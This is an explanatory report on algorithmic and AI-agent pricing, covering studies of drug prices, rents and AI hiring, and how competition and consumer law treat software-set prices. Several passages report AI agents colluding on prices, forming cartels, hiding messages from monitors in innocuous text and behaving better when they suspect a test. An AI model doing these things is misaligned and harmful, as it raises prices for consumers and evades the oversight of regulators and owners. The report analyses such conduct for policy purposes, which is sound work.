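Software can also raise prices when only one seller has a fast program and nobody is trying to collude. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, studied how often the five largest online retailers of allergy medicines changed their prices and how they responded to each other. Two could change prices within an hour, one did so daily, and two did so early every Sunday morning.

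The fastest retailers quickly followed slower rivals' price changes and had the lowest prices. For the same products, the retailer that updated prices daily charged 10% more than the fastest retailer, and those that updated weekly charged about 30% more. These differences do not by themselves show that fast software lowers prices.

Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms?* explains why software that undercuts a rival may not lower prices. Suppose two shops would each charge $15 if they set prices by hand, and one installs a program that always charges $3 less than the other. The shop without the program can no longer win customers by cutting its price, because the program would follow within the hour. It does better by raising its price to, say, $20, and the program then charges $17. Customers always find one shop cheaper than the other, but both now charge more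 than $15.

A program can have this effect without using a fixed discount. Suppose that in the two-seller game from the pricing experiments, the fast seller charges whatever earns it the most given the slow seller's current price, and the slow seller sets its own price knowing this. By the demand formula, the slow seller would charge 1.64 and the fast one 1.54, while both would charge 1.47 if they set prices at the same time. For every 100 potential customers, the slow seller would earn 23.7 and the fast one 29.5, compared with 22.3 each under simultaneous pricing. Neither seller is making a threat or giving up profit to help the other.

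Brown and MacKay fitted a model of this kind to the medicine prices. They estimated that the five retailers charged 5% more on average than they would have if all had set prices at the same time, which raised their profits by 10% and reduced consumer surplus by 4%. These estimates depend on the model, because the researchers did not observe the same market without fast software. Differences in pricing speed may explain only part of the 30% price gap, since a retailer with more loyal customers could charge more regardless of how fast it changes prices.

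### One pricing tool for many landlords

Many large American landlords use software from the same company, RealPage, to help set rents. The software forecasts demand from large amounts of market data and recommends a rent for each apartment. It does not bargain with or talk to tenants. RealPage settled a federal lawsuit over the software in November 2025.

Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, collected evidence by hand on which management companies used pricing software between 2005 and 2019. By 2019, about a quarter of the apartment buildings in their data used it. During the 2008–2010 recession, these buildings charged lower rents and had fewer empty apartments than similar buildings without the software. During the 2014–2016 recovery, they charged higher rents and had more empty apartments. Software that only helped landlords react to the market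 faster could have produced both results.

Calder-Wang and Kim therefore tested whether landlords with the same software priced as though they were one company. When a building raises its rent, some of its tenants move to other buildings. A landlord acting alone counts every departing tenant as a loss. Landlords who share profits don't count a move to another member's building as a loss, so they can charge more. The researchers estimated how readily renters switch between buildings and used this to calculate what each building's costs must have been under each kind of pricing. They then checked which set of costs was more plausible, meaning unrelated to factors that shouldn't affect costs.

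The test favoured joint pricing among landlords who used the same program, but not among users of different programs. For 2019, the researchers calculate that joint pricing added $25 a month to the average rent. They put the total for 4.2 million apartments at about $1.5 billion a year, although $25 a month each comes to $1.26 billion. They don't claim to have found an agreement. For the period after RealPage bought its main competitor's program in December 2017, the test gave no significant result for full coordination across the merged company.

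The White House Council of Economic Advisers had published a much higher estimate in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024).

| | Council of Economic Advisers | Calder-Wang and Kim |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the estimate | 2023 | 2019 |
| Rents and software use | Averages for metropolitan areas | Individual buildings |
| Joint pricing | Assumed, citing earlier research | Tested |
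| Extra rent per month | $70 (4%) | $25 |

Both estimates depend on the elasticity of demand, the percentage of tenants that a landlord loses by raising the rent 1%. For a landlord with a cost of c per apartment and an elasticity of ε, the most profitable rent is

p = c × ε ÷ (ε − 1)

Suppose the cost is $1,000 and a single building faces an elasticity of 2.5, so its most profitable rent is $1,667. A group of buildings faces a lower elasticity because some tenants who leave one building move to another in the group. The group's most profitable rent is $23 higher than the single building's if its elasticity is 2.45, and $69 higher if its elasticity is 2.36. A difference of less than 0.1 in the group's estimated elasticity could therefore explain nearly all of the disagreement. Calder-Wang and Kim's figure seems more reliable because it is based on data for individual buildings. The Council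 calls its total of $3.8 billion a lower bound because landlords without the software may also raise their rents when competitors do.

Doane, Froeb and colleagues urge caution about even the smaller estimate. *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case* puts the rent increase at roughly 1.5%, citing an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's paper, and argues that landlords in this market would gain little by coordinating. American apartment buildings were 94.3% full on average in February 2026. A full building cannot take in tenants who leave a more expensive one, so landlords have little competition to suppress. Better forecasts could even lower rents, because a landlord who is more certain about future demand has less reason to leave an apartment empty in the hope of a higher-paying tenant. These arguments come from a theoretical model, and two of the paper's four authors have worked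 as consultants on algorithmic price-fixing cases. Even if the 1.5% figure is right, it adds up to a lot of money across millions of apartments.

It is also unclear whether the higher rents come from collusion. Landlords who learn more about the market from pooled data might change their rents even if they were still competing independently. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, are developing a way to tell how much of the increase better information could explain. Tenants pay the same higher rents in either case, but the remedy might depend on the cause.

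### Firms that hire people for AI pricing

The studies above each cover one kind of market. *The rise of AI pricing* (Adams, Fang and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole American economy. Firms rarely announce that they use AI to set prices, so the researchers searched nearly all online job advertisements from 2010 to early 2024 and found 24,461 that asked for AI skills and contained the word "pricing".

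The share of pricing jobs that involved AI grew more than tenfold over the period, though it peaked at only 1.5%, in 2021. The growth spread to most industries. Firms that advertised these jobs also had faster growth in sales, staff and markups (how far prices exceed costs). The Kansas City Fed's *Who Uses AI for Pricing?* (Adams, Liu and Miller, 2026) reports that an AI share one percentage point higher is associated with 0.3% more cumulative growth in markups. If the markup is the ratio of price to cost and costs stay the same, that adds about 30 cents to a $100 product.

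These figures don't show that AI caused the growth, because adoption was far from random. Firms that were already large in 2010 were much more likely to adopt, probably because they could spread the cost of an AI team over more sales. More productive firms and those that spent more on research were also more likely to adopt. Such firms might have raised their markups anyway, by launching better products or outgrowing their rivals. The measure is also rough, because it misses firms that only subscribe to a pricing tool, and the consultancy Deloitte, which posted the most AI pricing jobs, may have hired many of these people to advise clients.

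Even if AI did raise markups, collusion need not be the reason. Adams and colleagues explain their results with a theoretical model in which the firm has no competitors and earns more because AI helps it learn what different customers will pay.

### Grocery tests and air fares

In Instacart's price tests, volunteers saw prices for the same eggs at one Safeway that differed by up to 20%, from $3.99 to $4.79 a box. Instacart said the prices were random. A company can use random prices to learn what people will pay without using personal data, because it can see how many still buy at a higher price. If the eggs cost the shop $3.00 a box, for example, it makes $0.99 at the lowest price and $1.79 at the highest. The highest price is then more profitable as long as at least 56% of the people who would buy at the lowest price would still pay it.

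The volunteers showed that shoppers saw different prices, but not that they paid more on average. Showing that would require knowing the prices before the test and how many people saw each price. A company could also use the results of such a test to lower a price if too many customers were leaving without buying.

Less is known about airlines. Fish and colleagues name Delta and Virgin Atlantic as users of generative AI pricing tools, but adopting a tool is not evidence that fares rose. Airlines have used pricing algorithms for decades, so a researcher would have to separate the effect of the new tool from that of the software it replaced. Fares also change with the season, the route and the number of empty seats, so simply comparing fares before and after adoption is unreliable. No published study has isolated the effect of the new tools.

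### From older software to seller agents

As of early December 2026, there is no published field study of how prices change when sellers let language models set them. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) reports an experiment that comes closer than most to how small businesses might use such models. In it, 1,083 people recruited online chose pricing rules from a dashboard like those small online sellers use, with advisers built on Meta's Llama 3.3. They played five games of 50 rounds and could change their rules between games. But they were not professional sellers, and the market was not real.

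The effect of fast responses is the finding from older software most likely to apply to seller agents. A rival has little reason to cut its price if it expects a matching cut within minutes, whatever technology makes that cut. A shop could easily give a language-model agent a feed of competitors' prices and tell it to match them. Without such an instruction, the agent might respond only weakly, as the GPT-4 sellers did in the experiments by Fish and colleagues.

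A short test of a seller agent may miss its later effects on prices. A three-month trial at German petrol stations would probably have found no change in margins, and an early trial of Amazon repricers would have found lower prices. In both markets, the increase came later and depended on what rivals did. Language models start out with a good deal of business knowledge, so they may raise margins sooner than the German software did, but nobody has measured this outside a laboratory.

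The sizes of the price increases are much harder to apply to other markets. The 38% rise in German fuel margins started from only about 8 cents a litre, in a market where sellers offer nearly identical products and every price is publicly recorded. Rents rose by a much smaller percentage, possibly because the buildings were nearly full.

All these studies also concern prices that competitors could observe or that a shared program recommended to them. A seller agent that bargains in a private chat can give a discount without rivals finding out, and collusion is harder to sustain when rivals miss most price cuts. The German results therefore apply better to agents that change list prices than to agents that haggle. But private bargaining makes it easier to charge individual customers more, and the petrol, Amazon and rental studies did not test for that. No public register records what an agent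 offers each customer, so researchers would need access to firms' chat records.

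## Whether competition law reaches prices that no person agreed on

Competition law mostly forbids agreements between competitors, not high prices, and AI agents can raise prices without any person agreeing to it. Fuel prices rose in German postcodes where both petrol stations had adopted pricing software. The owners would have been running an illegal cartel if they had agreed on that increase, but even though drivers paid the same, the owners probably broke no law if each program only tracked the other station's prices and responded to them.

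### What counts as an agreement

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Competitors violate it by agreeing on a price, even a reasonable one. But courts have held since the 1950s that sellers do not conspire merely by knowingly copying each other's prices.

EU law is somewhat wider because Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements. In a concerted practice, competitors knowingly cooperate instead of facing the risks of competition, without reaching an agreement. This still requires direct or indirect contact between them. If one seller emails another its planned prices for next month, a court may presume that the recipient took them into account. UK law has the same two categories.

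The American law professor Donald Turner gave the classic defence of this rule in 1962. He argued that a shop that considers how its rivals will respond before it cuts a price is acting as any sensible shop would, and that a court could not order it to stop without telling it to ignore obvious facts or setting the price itself. Richard Posner, later a federal judge, replied in 1969 that sellers choose to go along with a high price, much as people accept an offer, so the law could treat tacit collusion as an agreement. The courts have mostly sided with Turner. AI agents weaken part of his argument, because a court could order a firm to cut off its agent's access to rivals' prices, whereas it cannot make a manager forget them.

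Cartel members rarely sign contracts, so American courts also accept indirect evidence. One kind is behaviour that would hurt a seller unless its rivals agreed to do the same, such as keeping a price high when others could undercut it. Such evidence could mislead a court when AI agents set the prices. In Lee's experiment, Gemini sellers kept their prices up while DeepSeek sellers undercut them and earned more. Gemini's behaviour would look like evidence of a conspiracy, but its prices stayed up because it had almost stopped adjusting them.

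The table applies these rules to four ways in which sellers' software could keep prices high.

| Situation | United States | EU and UK |
|---|---|---|
| Software carries out a cartel that people agreed on | Settled, illegal | Settled, illegal |
| Competitors use one pricing tool | Arguable, and stronger if it pools confidential data | Settled if it passes on confidential data, otherwise arguable |
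| Agents message each other and fix a minimum price | Arguable, probably illegal | Arguable, probably illegal |
| Agents only watch each other's prices | No liability | No liability, but the UK can impose remedies |

### From a poster cartel to a shared pricing tool

In a 2016 British case, two online poster sellers had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and used pricing software to keep to the agreement. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) calls this kind of conduct "unambiguously illegal". According to Bostoen's *Artificial Intelligence and Competition Law*, US authorities also took enforcement action over the fixing of poster prices on Amazon. The result would be the same if the sellers had used language-model agents, because people made the agreement.

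Software can also spread the effects of an agreement to sellers who never joined it. In 2018 the European Commission fined four electronics manufacturers €111 million for restricting the prices that online retailers could charge, according to Mondaq's *Europe Steps Up Antitrust Enforcement Against Algorithmic Pricing*. Many large retailers used programs that automatically adjusted their prices to those of competitors, so if a manufacturer made one shop raise its price, the programs at other shops could raise theirs too. The Commission did not fine those other shops.

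Competitors that buy the same pricing tool each have a contract with its supplier but not with each other. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with the supplier as the hub and the sellers as the spokes. They argue about the rim, meaning an understanding among the sellers.

The EU's leading case concerned Eturas, a booking system that Lithuanian travel agencies shared. Its administrator sent the agencies a message saying the system would cap online discounts at 3%. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that an agency that knew of the message could be presumed to have colluded, unless it had publicly distanced itself, reported the matter or shown in some other way that it had not gone along. This applied even if the agencies had never spoken to each other.

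American courts have been more reluctant. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a federal appeals court in August 2025 rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. The software did not pass one hotel's confidential data to another, and the hotels could ignore its recommendations. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce American competition law, had taken a tougher line in another hotel case in March 2024, warning that hotels "cannot use algorithms to evade antitrust laws" (quoted in Jain and Kiran, 2025, *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*).

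Under the reasoning in *Cendyn*, two shops probably face little risk of antitrust liability for using agents that run on the same language model, as long as the model's provider keeps their data separate. A claim would be stronger if the provider retrained the model on both shops' confidential sales data and the model then advised both on prices, which would be closer to the conduct alleged against RealPage.

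### What RealPage agreed to

The Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property managers to the case in January 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), landlords gave RealPage confidential data about leases, renewal offers and occupancy, and its software used that data to recommend rents to competing landlords. The government said the landlords had agreed both to share sensitive information through RealPage and to use software they knew would align their rents.

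The claim about alignment matters more for AI agents. It is that many separate contracts with one supplier are harmful because of what the software does, apart from the data it shares. RealPage's products had "guardrails", rules that overrode the normal calculation in ways that tended to push rents up. But the government also alleged that landlords discussed pricing strategies at RealPage's meetings. Competing shops that use the same chatbot would not normally do this.

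No court has decided whether these allegations are true. RealPage says its use of data helped lower rents, according to Rico (2025). The company and the Justice Department announced a settlement in November 2025. Dixon (2026) reported on 19 May in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* that a federal judge had approved it. RealPage pays no damages under the deal and, according to WSOC-TV, does not have to admit wrongdoing.

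| Subject | What the settlement requires of RealPage |
|---|---|
| Calculating a rent | Use only public data and the landlord's own confidential data, with narrow exceptions |
| Training its models | Use competitors' confidential data only if it is at least 12 months old and not from a current lease |
| Location | Not train current models on areas smaller than a state, or use confidential data to train future ones on areas smaller than the country |
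| Limits on rent changes | Treat increases and decreases alike, and let each landlord choose the limit |
| Automatic acceptance | Let each landlord set the conditions, and never obstruct a landlord who rejects a recommendation |
| Supervision | Accept a monitor for three years, which the government can extend by up to 18 months |

The settlement sets different rules for training the software and for using it. Suppose a landlord uses it to set the rent for a two-bedroom apartment in Charlotte. RealPage may have trained its model partly on competitors' old leases, to learn how tenants generally respond to rents. But when the software calculates this rent, it can't use what the building across the street charged a new tenant last week, unless that figure is public. If the landlord's building has too little history of its own, the software can use data from another owner's building, but only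 one in a different metropolitan area.

*RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, by the law firm Taft, calls the federal case "much ado about nothing" because landlords can carry on mostly as before. That seems too dismissive, because current data from competitors was central to the complaint and RealPage has given it up. But Taft is right that landlords can keep using the software, and public listings might give it enough information to keep rents high. The settlement also binds only RealPage and sets no precedent for other pricing tools.

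Nine states are continuing their own claims against RealPage. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026), a court refused to dismiss them around the start of October 2026. The allegations could therefore amount to a violation if the states prove them. One of the landlords, LivCor, has settled for $7 million and will stop using other landlords' private data to set rents. In a separate District of Columbia case, the judge has cancelled the jury trial set for March 2027, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

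### California's law on common pricing algorithms

California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, amends the Cartwright Act, the state's main competition law, and applies to every industry. Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* explains that a pricing algorithm is "common" under the law if two or more businesses use it and it relies on competitors' data to set prices or other terms. Alston & Bird (2025) add that this data can be public.

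Suppose two bicycle shops use the same repricing tool, which reads prices from both shops' websites. The tool would be a common pricing algorithm under California's new law, but the shops would break that law only if they used the tool as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or if one business coerced another into adopting a price the tool recommended. Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* therefore argues that the new law may cover little that the old one did not. The rule on coercion seems to add something, because it can apply to a supplier that pressures its customers even if the customers have no understanding with each other.

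California's change to what a complaint must contain could matter more for AI agents. The evidence that agents colluded would mostly be in their instructions and message logs, which customers cannot see before they sue. Under the federal rule, which the Supreme Court tightened in 2007, a complaint that shows only that prices rose together usually fails before the customers can see the logs. In California, a complaint must still make a conspiracy plausible, but it no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Morgan Lewis' *California’s Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026) says it is unclear whether federal courts will apply the easier standard. Even if a complaint survives, the customers would probably lose later if the logs show that the agents never communicated.

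### New York's blocked ban

New York went further, but only for residential rents. Its law took effect on 15 December 2025 and made it the first state to ban algorithmic tools for setting them, according to Morgan Lewis' *New York Bans Algorithmic Rent-Setting Tools, Signaling Heightened State Antitrust Enforcement* (2025). One provision forbids landlords to set rents on the recommendation of software with a "coordinating function", which broadly means that it collects data from several landlords, analyses it and recommends rents or other lease terms. A tenant would not have to show that the landlords had agreed on anything.

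RealPage sued before the law took effect, arguing that rent recommendations are speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. On 29 September 2026, a federal judge in Manhattan blocked that provision while the case proceeds. Devlin (2026), in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*, explains that the court treated the recommendations as commercial speech, even though software produces them. New York must therefore show a reasonable fit between the ban and its goals, and the court thought the state would probably fail to do so. The judge called the decision a "close call", and Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* reports that RealPage was only "marginally" likely to win.

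New York has asked the judge to reconsider. Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law* reports that RealPage opposes the request. If the judge's reasoning stands, other laws that restrict what pricing tools may recommend could also be blocked. AB 325 looks safer because it targets agreements and coercion, which courts have long let states punish even when people carry them out in words. An agent that changes prices on a shop's website by itself might also get less protection than RealPage, since it is not advising anyone.

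### Federal guidance and bills

Businesses now have less guidance on what federal law allows than they did a few years ago. They could previously rely on a policy from the 1990s that described safe ways to exchange price data. A third party had to collect the data, which had to be more than three months old, and each published figure had to combine data from at least five firms, none of which contributed more than a quarter. The agencies withdrew that policy in 2023, and in December 2024 they also withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors.

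On 23 February 2026, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into new guidelines. The department's *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Seek Public Comment* lists algorithmic pricing among the possible topics, and DLA Piper (2026) gives 24 April as the deadline for comments. The agencies were still working on the revision in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) published the views of a panel of former officials and other experts. Several panellists wanted the safe harbours back, and one asked specifically about pricing tools that use confidential data from several rivals. The American Action Forum warns in *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges* against rules so detailed that they discourage useful cooperation.

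The Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act, which Senator Amy Klobuchar reintroduced in January 2025, would forbid pricing algorithms that use competitors' confidential data. It would also let courts presume an agreement when competitors share such data through an algorithm to raise prices. The bill does not appear to have become law, and even if it did, it would do little about agents that only read prices on public websites.

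### When agents write to each other

In Anthropic's pricing game, Claude agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices. If human sales staff had sent those messages, their employers would almost certainly be liable, even if no manager knew. A ban on such messages in the staff handbook would give the employers little protection. In 1972 a federal appeals court held Hilton Hotels responsible for a purchasing agent who had threatened a supplier as part of an illegal boycott, although the company had told him not to.

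Competition law could treat an AI agent like an employee. The European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors take roughly this approach, comparing an algorithm to an employee or consultant who works under the firm's direction or control. According to Lexgo's *Agentic AI*, the guidelines state that pricing practices that are illegal offline will very probably be illegal online too, and that companies generally can't avoid liability by blaming an algorithm.

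A firm is likely to be liable if its AI agents agree on prices with another firm's agents, but this is not settled, because no court appears to have decided a case in which agents made the agreement themselves. The firm could argue that a conspiracy is a meeting of minds and that no mind took part. But companies do not have minds either, and courts have long attributed to them what their staff know and do. Excusing a firm because it used software would also give every cartel a reason to use software. The firm's argument is stronger in a criminal case, where American prosecutors have to prove intent.

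In the Eturas ruling, the travel agencies' liability depended on whether they knew about the message. If a firm's AI agent receives a proposal to fix prices and the firm never reads the log, a court would have to decide whether the firm knew, and a finding that it didn't would give firms a reason to leave their logs unread.

An agent that ignores a competitor's price proposal could put its owner at risk in Europe, where a firm that stays silent after receiving one may have to prove that it did not go along with it. In Andon Labs' Arena, GPT-5.5 never accepted Fable 5's invitations to join a cartel. A European shop would be safer if its agent refused such invitations in writing and alerted a person. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act does not cover an invitation that nobody accepts, but the FTC can treat the invitation itself as an unfair method of competition.

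Agents might also hide their messages. The CMA mentions an experiment by Motwani and colleagues in which agents told not to share sensitive information learned to conceal it in a harmless-looking message about the weather. Competition law would still treat a concealed agreement as an agreement, but a regulator would have to find it. Public prices can also carry messages. In the early 1990s, the Justice Department accused several American airlines of negotiating through a shared fare database, where they announced future fares and attached codes showing which rival's fare they were answering, and the airlines settled. Agents that posted and withdrew prices as signals might face a similar claim.

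### When agents only watch

Under current law, agents that read each other's prices and set their own are like Turner's sensible shop, which takes its rivals' prices into account without agreeing on anything with them. This covers most of the experiments that worry economists, including those by Fish and colleagues, in which GPT-4 sellers kept prices high without communicating. The owners would not be liable in the United States. In the EU they would be liable only if a regulator could show some form of contact or rule out other plausible explanations for the prices, such as a shared tendency of the two language models to avoid price wars.

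The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) notes that it may be able to address coordination through a market investigation without establishing whether firms reached an understanding. Such an investigation examines a whole market and can end in orders that change how firms behave. No fines follow, because the investigation does not require a breach of the law. It usually takes about a year and a half, and a firm may have replaced its pricing model twice by then.

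The European Commission has no general power of this kind, although it considered asking for one in 2020. Its officials emphasise how far the existing rules reach. MLex reports that Linsey McCallum, a deputy director-general in its competition department, told a conference that EU enforcers do not need to prove an "agreement". She said that a large exercise on pricing algorithms had found what looked like red flags. Freshfields' *EU steps up on algorithmic pricing cartels* reports that she also confirmed that several investigations were under way but named no companies or sectors, so it is unclear whether any concerns software that acted without human instruction. The Commission's chief competition economist, Emanuele Tarantino, seems less sure that the current rules are enough. MLex's *AI agents need close antitrust attention, EU's chief competition economist says* reports that he thinks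 agents colluding on their own initiative call for "serious reflections".

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, also asked in its 2017 paper *Algorithms and Collusion* whether the legal idea of an agreement still fitted markets in which software reacts to software. The paper discussed rules on the design of algorithms but did not recommend them. The OECD returned to the subject in 2023.

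### Whether existing law is enough

Lawyers who oppose new rules can point out that existing rules have dealt with nearly every real case so far. The poster sellers had an agreement, the Lithuanian travel agencies received a message, and RealPage had contracts and confidential data. Nobody has yet shown that language-model agents raised prices in a real market without any of these. Legislators who act now would be writing rules for behaviour known only from simulations, and might discourage software that responds quickly to demand or helps a small shop compete.

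Agents may make ordinary cartels easier to prove. Human managers can fix prices in person and leave no written record, but Anthropic's agents put their proposal in plain English in a channel that a regulator could ask to read. Many agents also record their reasons. Before moving toward price-fixing, Opus 5 noted that the practice could break the Sherman Act. A similar note from a human manager would help a prosecutor.

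Enforcement also depends on somebody knowing about the cartel. The CMA now offers leniency to firms that report the exchange of sensitive information through a shared algorithm, and rewards of up to £250,000 to people who inform on cartels. These incentives work when an employee or business partner has something to report, but nobody does if two agents fix a price and no person reads their messages. The CMA is also screening markets for algorithmic collusion, partly with AI, which could help, although screening can only show that prices look suspicious.

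The argument that existing competition law is sufficient is therefore strong where people, messages or pooled data are involved, but weak where agents only watch public prices. Nobody knows how often such agents keep prices high outside the laboratory, so it is unclear how much this weakness matters.

### Liability for high prices themselves

The most direct reform would drop the requirement of an agreement and penalise sellers whose prices stay above the competitive level. It would treat all four situations in the table alike, and firms could no longer benefit from not knowing what their agents do.

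The main objection is that a judge would have to estimate the competitive price from disputed evidence, and might punish a shop for having a better product. Garra's penalties would face the same objection outside a simulation.

Courts would also struggle to decide who should pay, because the seller that charges more may profit less, as Gemini did against DeepSeek in Lee's markets. A fine based on the overcharge per item would fall more heavily on Gemini, while one based on profit would fall more heavily on DeepSeek, the cheaper seller. Penalising the seller that undercuts could easily raise prices.

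In 2018 Harrington proposed a narrower version that would prohibit certain kinds of pricing algorithm, mainly those that reward rivals for high prices and punish them for cuts. A court can test an algorithm in a way it can't test a manager, by feeding it a rival's price cut and observing the response. The court wouldn't have to estimate the competitive price, but the test would miss the high prices without threats that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues described, and perhaps most of what GPT-4 did, since the retaliation measured in its case was so mild.

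### Testing agents and their instructions

Jain and Kiran, two software engineers, propose that firms test an agent before it sets real prices, by simulating a market with several versions of its instructions and looking for signs of coordination. They would also make firms disclose those instructions and have regulators explain when similar instructions create a legal risk. The CMA already suggests that firms stress-test the wording of prompts and add explicit bans on collusion.

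Jain and Kiran support this with a small experiment on Google's Gemini, in which two firms chose how much of two products to make. The firms took five rounds to specialise partially when told to dominate the market and undercut the competitor, but split the market completely after two rounds when given neutral instructions about efficiency. Each version ran for only ten rounds, so the evidence is weak, but it agrees with Fish and colleagues' finding that a phrase about undercutting lowers prices.

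It also shows why prompts are hard to regulate. The instructions that led to the faster split contained nothing a lawyer would object to. A regulator could hardly ban the word "efficiency", and requiring every shop to tell its agent to dominate the market would be odd. A shop can rewrite its prompt in a minute, and the same prompt may have a different effect after the provider updates the model. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' experiment, an explicit ban on collusion did not reliably change the agents' behaviour.

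Disclosure could also backfire. If shops published their agents' instructions, each could work out how its rivals would respond to a price cut, which is what sellers need to know to collude. Firms would have to give the instructions to the regulator in confidence. Testing has a similar problem, because the result depends on the other sellers' agents. A shop can test its agent against a copy of that agent but not against a competitor's, and a joint test would require the two shops to share their pricing strategies. Some agents also identify their setting as a possible simulation and may behave better because of it.

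Even so, a test could catch the worst cases. An agent that keeps forming cartels in simulated businesses, as Fable 5 did, should not set prices unsupervised.

### Duties on model providers

A few companies make the models that most seller agents run on, so a legal duty on those companies could affect thousands of shops. Lawmakers could require them to test models for collusion, or forbid them to train on one business's confidential prices and then advise its competitors. The second duty partly exists already, as the CMA warns pricing consultants that they can break the law by giving rivals recommendations based on confidential information from each. The same principle might apply to a model provider that sold pricing advice.

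Testing by providers seems feasible, since Opus 5.5 refused to join cartels that its predecessor had joined. However, a provider rarely knows what a shop has told its agent or who the shop's competitors are. It could find out by reading its business customers' conversations, but a provider that monitors competing shops' pricing begins to resemble the hub of a hub-and-spoke cartel. A ban on training with shared data would also not remove the similarity that results when two shops use the same model. And if the law made providers responsible for collusion, shops might take less care over their own instructions.

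### Limits on data and on repricing speed

Limits on data have the best support in law, because the RealPage settlement already imposes such limits. They also have some support from experiments by Keppo and colleagues, in which prices rose less when one seller could not see its rival's prices.

Agents can keep prices high using only public prices and their own results, as the GPT-4 sellers did. Hiding public prices from agents would mean hiding them from shoppers and comparison sites too, or forbidding a shop's software to read what its staff could look up by hand. The settlement's 12-month rule suits apartments, which tenants rent by the year. Year-old data would be nearly useless to a shop that changes prices daily, and the shop can get recent prices from its competitors' websites.

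Slower repricing is another option. If sellers could change their prices only once a day, a shop that cut its price would keep the advantage for a whole day. In the market with four sellers, that advantage would outweigh the rivals' later punishment only for a very impatient seller. For a business that discounts future profit at 10% a year, prices would have to stay fixed for about six years before a cut became worthwhile.

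A limit on how often sellers can change prices would do more about the harm that Brown and MacKay studied, which comes from one seller changing prices faster than another. But it would also stop a grocer from marking down bread in the evening. Austria avoids this problem in its petrol market by letting stations cut prices at any time but raise them only at set times. Even then, a station that cannot raise its price again until the next day may hesitate to cut it.

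Since 2001, Western Australia has required petrol stations to publish their prices in advance and hold them for 24 hours. The economists David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos studied 15 years of prices in Perth, the state capital, and found that the stations gradually learned to coordinate anyway, without fast software. BP led the price increases, the others followed, and margins grew.

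## Whether consumer law protects people from an agent's offers

A shop can break consumer law with a single offer, while competition law usually requires some contact between sellers. Under consumer law, regulators also don't usually have to prove that anyone meant to mislead the customer. This makes it easier to apply to AI agents, whose owners often don't know what the agents have told people.

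### Misleading, unfair and aggressive selling

The main American rule is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive practices. An agent's statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to the purchase. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid and that is greater than any benefit to customers or competition.

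If an agent turns away 10,000 people who are each owed a $12 refund, the FTC can treat their small losses together as a substantial injury. Customers could hardly avoid the loss if they believed the agent, and only the shop gains. The practice would probably be unfair even if the agent never said anything false.

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers misleading statements, misleading omissions and aggressive selling, before, during and after a sale. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice applied it to a Hungarian cable company that had told a subscriber the wrong end date for the period he had paid for. He cancelled too late as a result, and the company billed him for the extra weeks. The court held that an honest mistake could still be a misleading practice, even if it affected only one person and he could have found the right date himself. A chatbot that invents a refund deadline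 for one customer presents a very similar case.

The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has similar rules but is stricter in one respect. If a priced offer omits important information, such as an unavoidable charge, the regulator doesn't have to show that the omission was likely to change anyone's decision.

| What the agent does | How the law would probably treat it |
|---|---|
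| Quotes a fare without an unavoidable fee | Deceptive in the US, a misleading omission in the EU and UK |
| Praises a laptop but leaves out a known fault | The same, if the fault would matter to an ordinary buyer |
| Falsely tells a worried caller that an offer ends tonight | Deceptive in the US, banned outright in the EU and UK |
| Denies a refund that the customer is owed | Unfair or deceptive in the US, misleading in the EU and UK |
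| Recommends the dearer of two equal flights for a commission | Depends largely on whether it discloses the commission |

The commission case is the least certain, and experiments on booking assistants suggest it could be common. EU law bans search results that hide paid rankings, and an agent's reply to a request for a cheap flight might count as a search result. But an agent that discloses the commission is still largely free to describe the sponsor's flight more warmly than the other one.

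### Guidance on agents, and few cases

A business is responsible for its agent's conduct as it would be for an employee's, even if another company built the agent. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) set this out in its March 2026 guidance and told firms to train agents to respect customers' legal rights and not to mislead people by omission. It also said that someone with suitable experience should regularly review the agent's conversations, and that firms should tell customers they are dealing with AI if that might affect their decisions. A British car dealer whose chatbot offered to buy a customer's car, as BMW Toronto's did, should therefore probably say that the offer came from software.

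Since April 2025 the CMA has been able, without going to court, to decide that a firm broke consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026) notes that these powers cover an agent's conduct in the same way as a person's. A retailer with a turnover of £50 million that overcharged 100,000 customers by £3 each would gain £300,000 and risk a fine of up to £5 million. In the US, a first breach of section 5 alone usually leads only to an order to stop, and fines follow if the firm breaks that order. Customers can't sue under section 5, but they often can under state laws.

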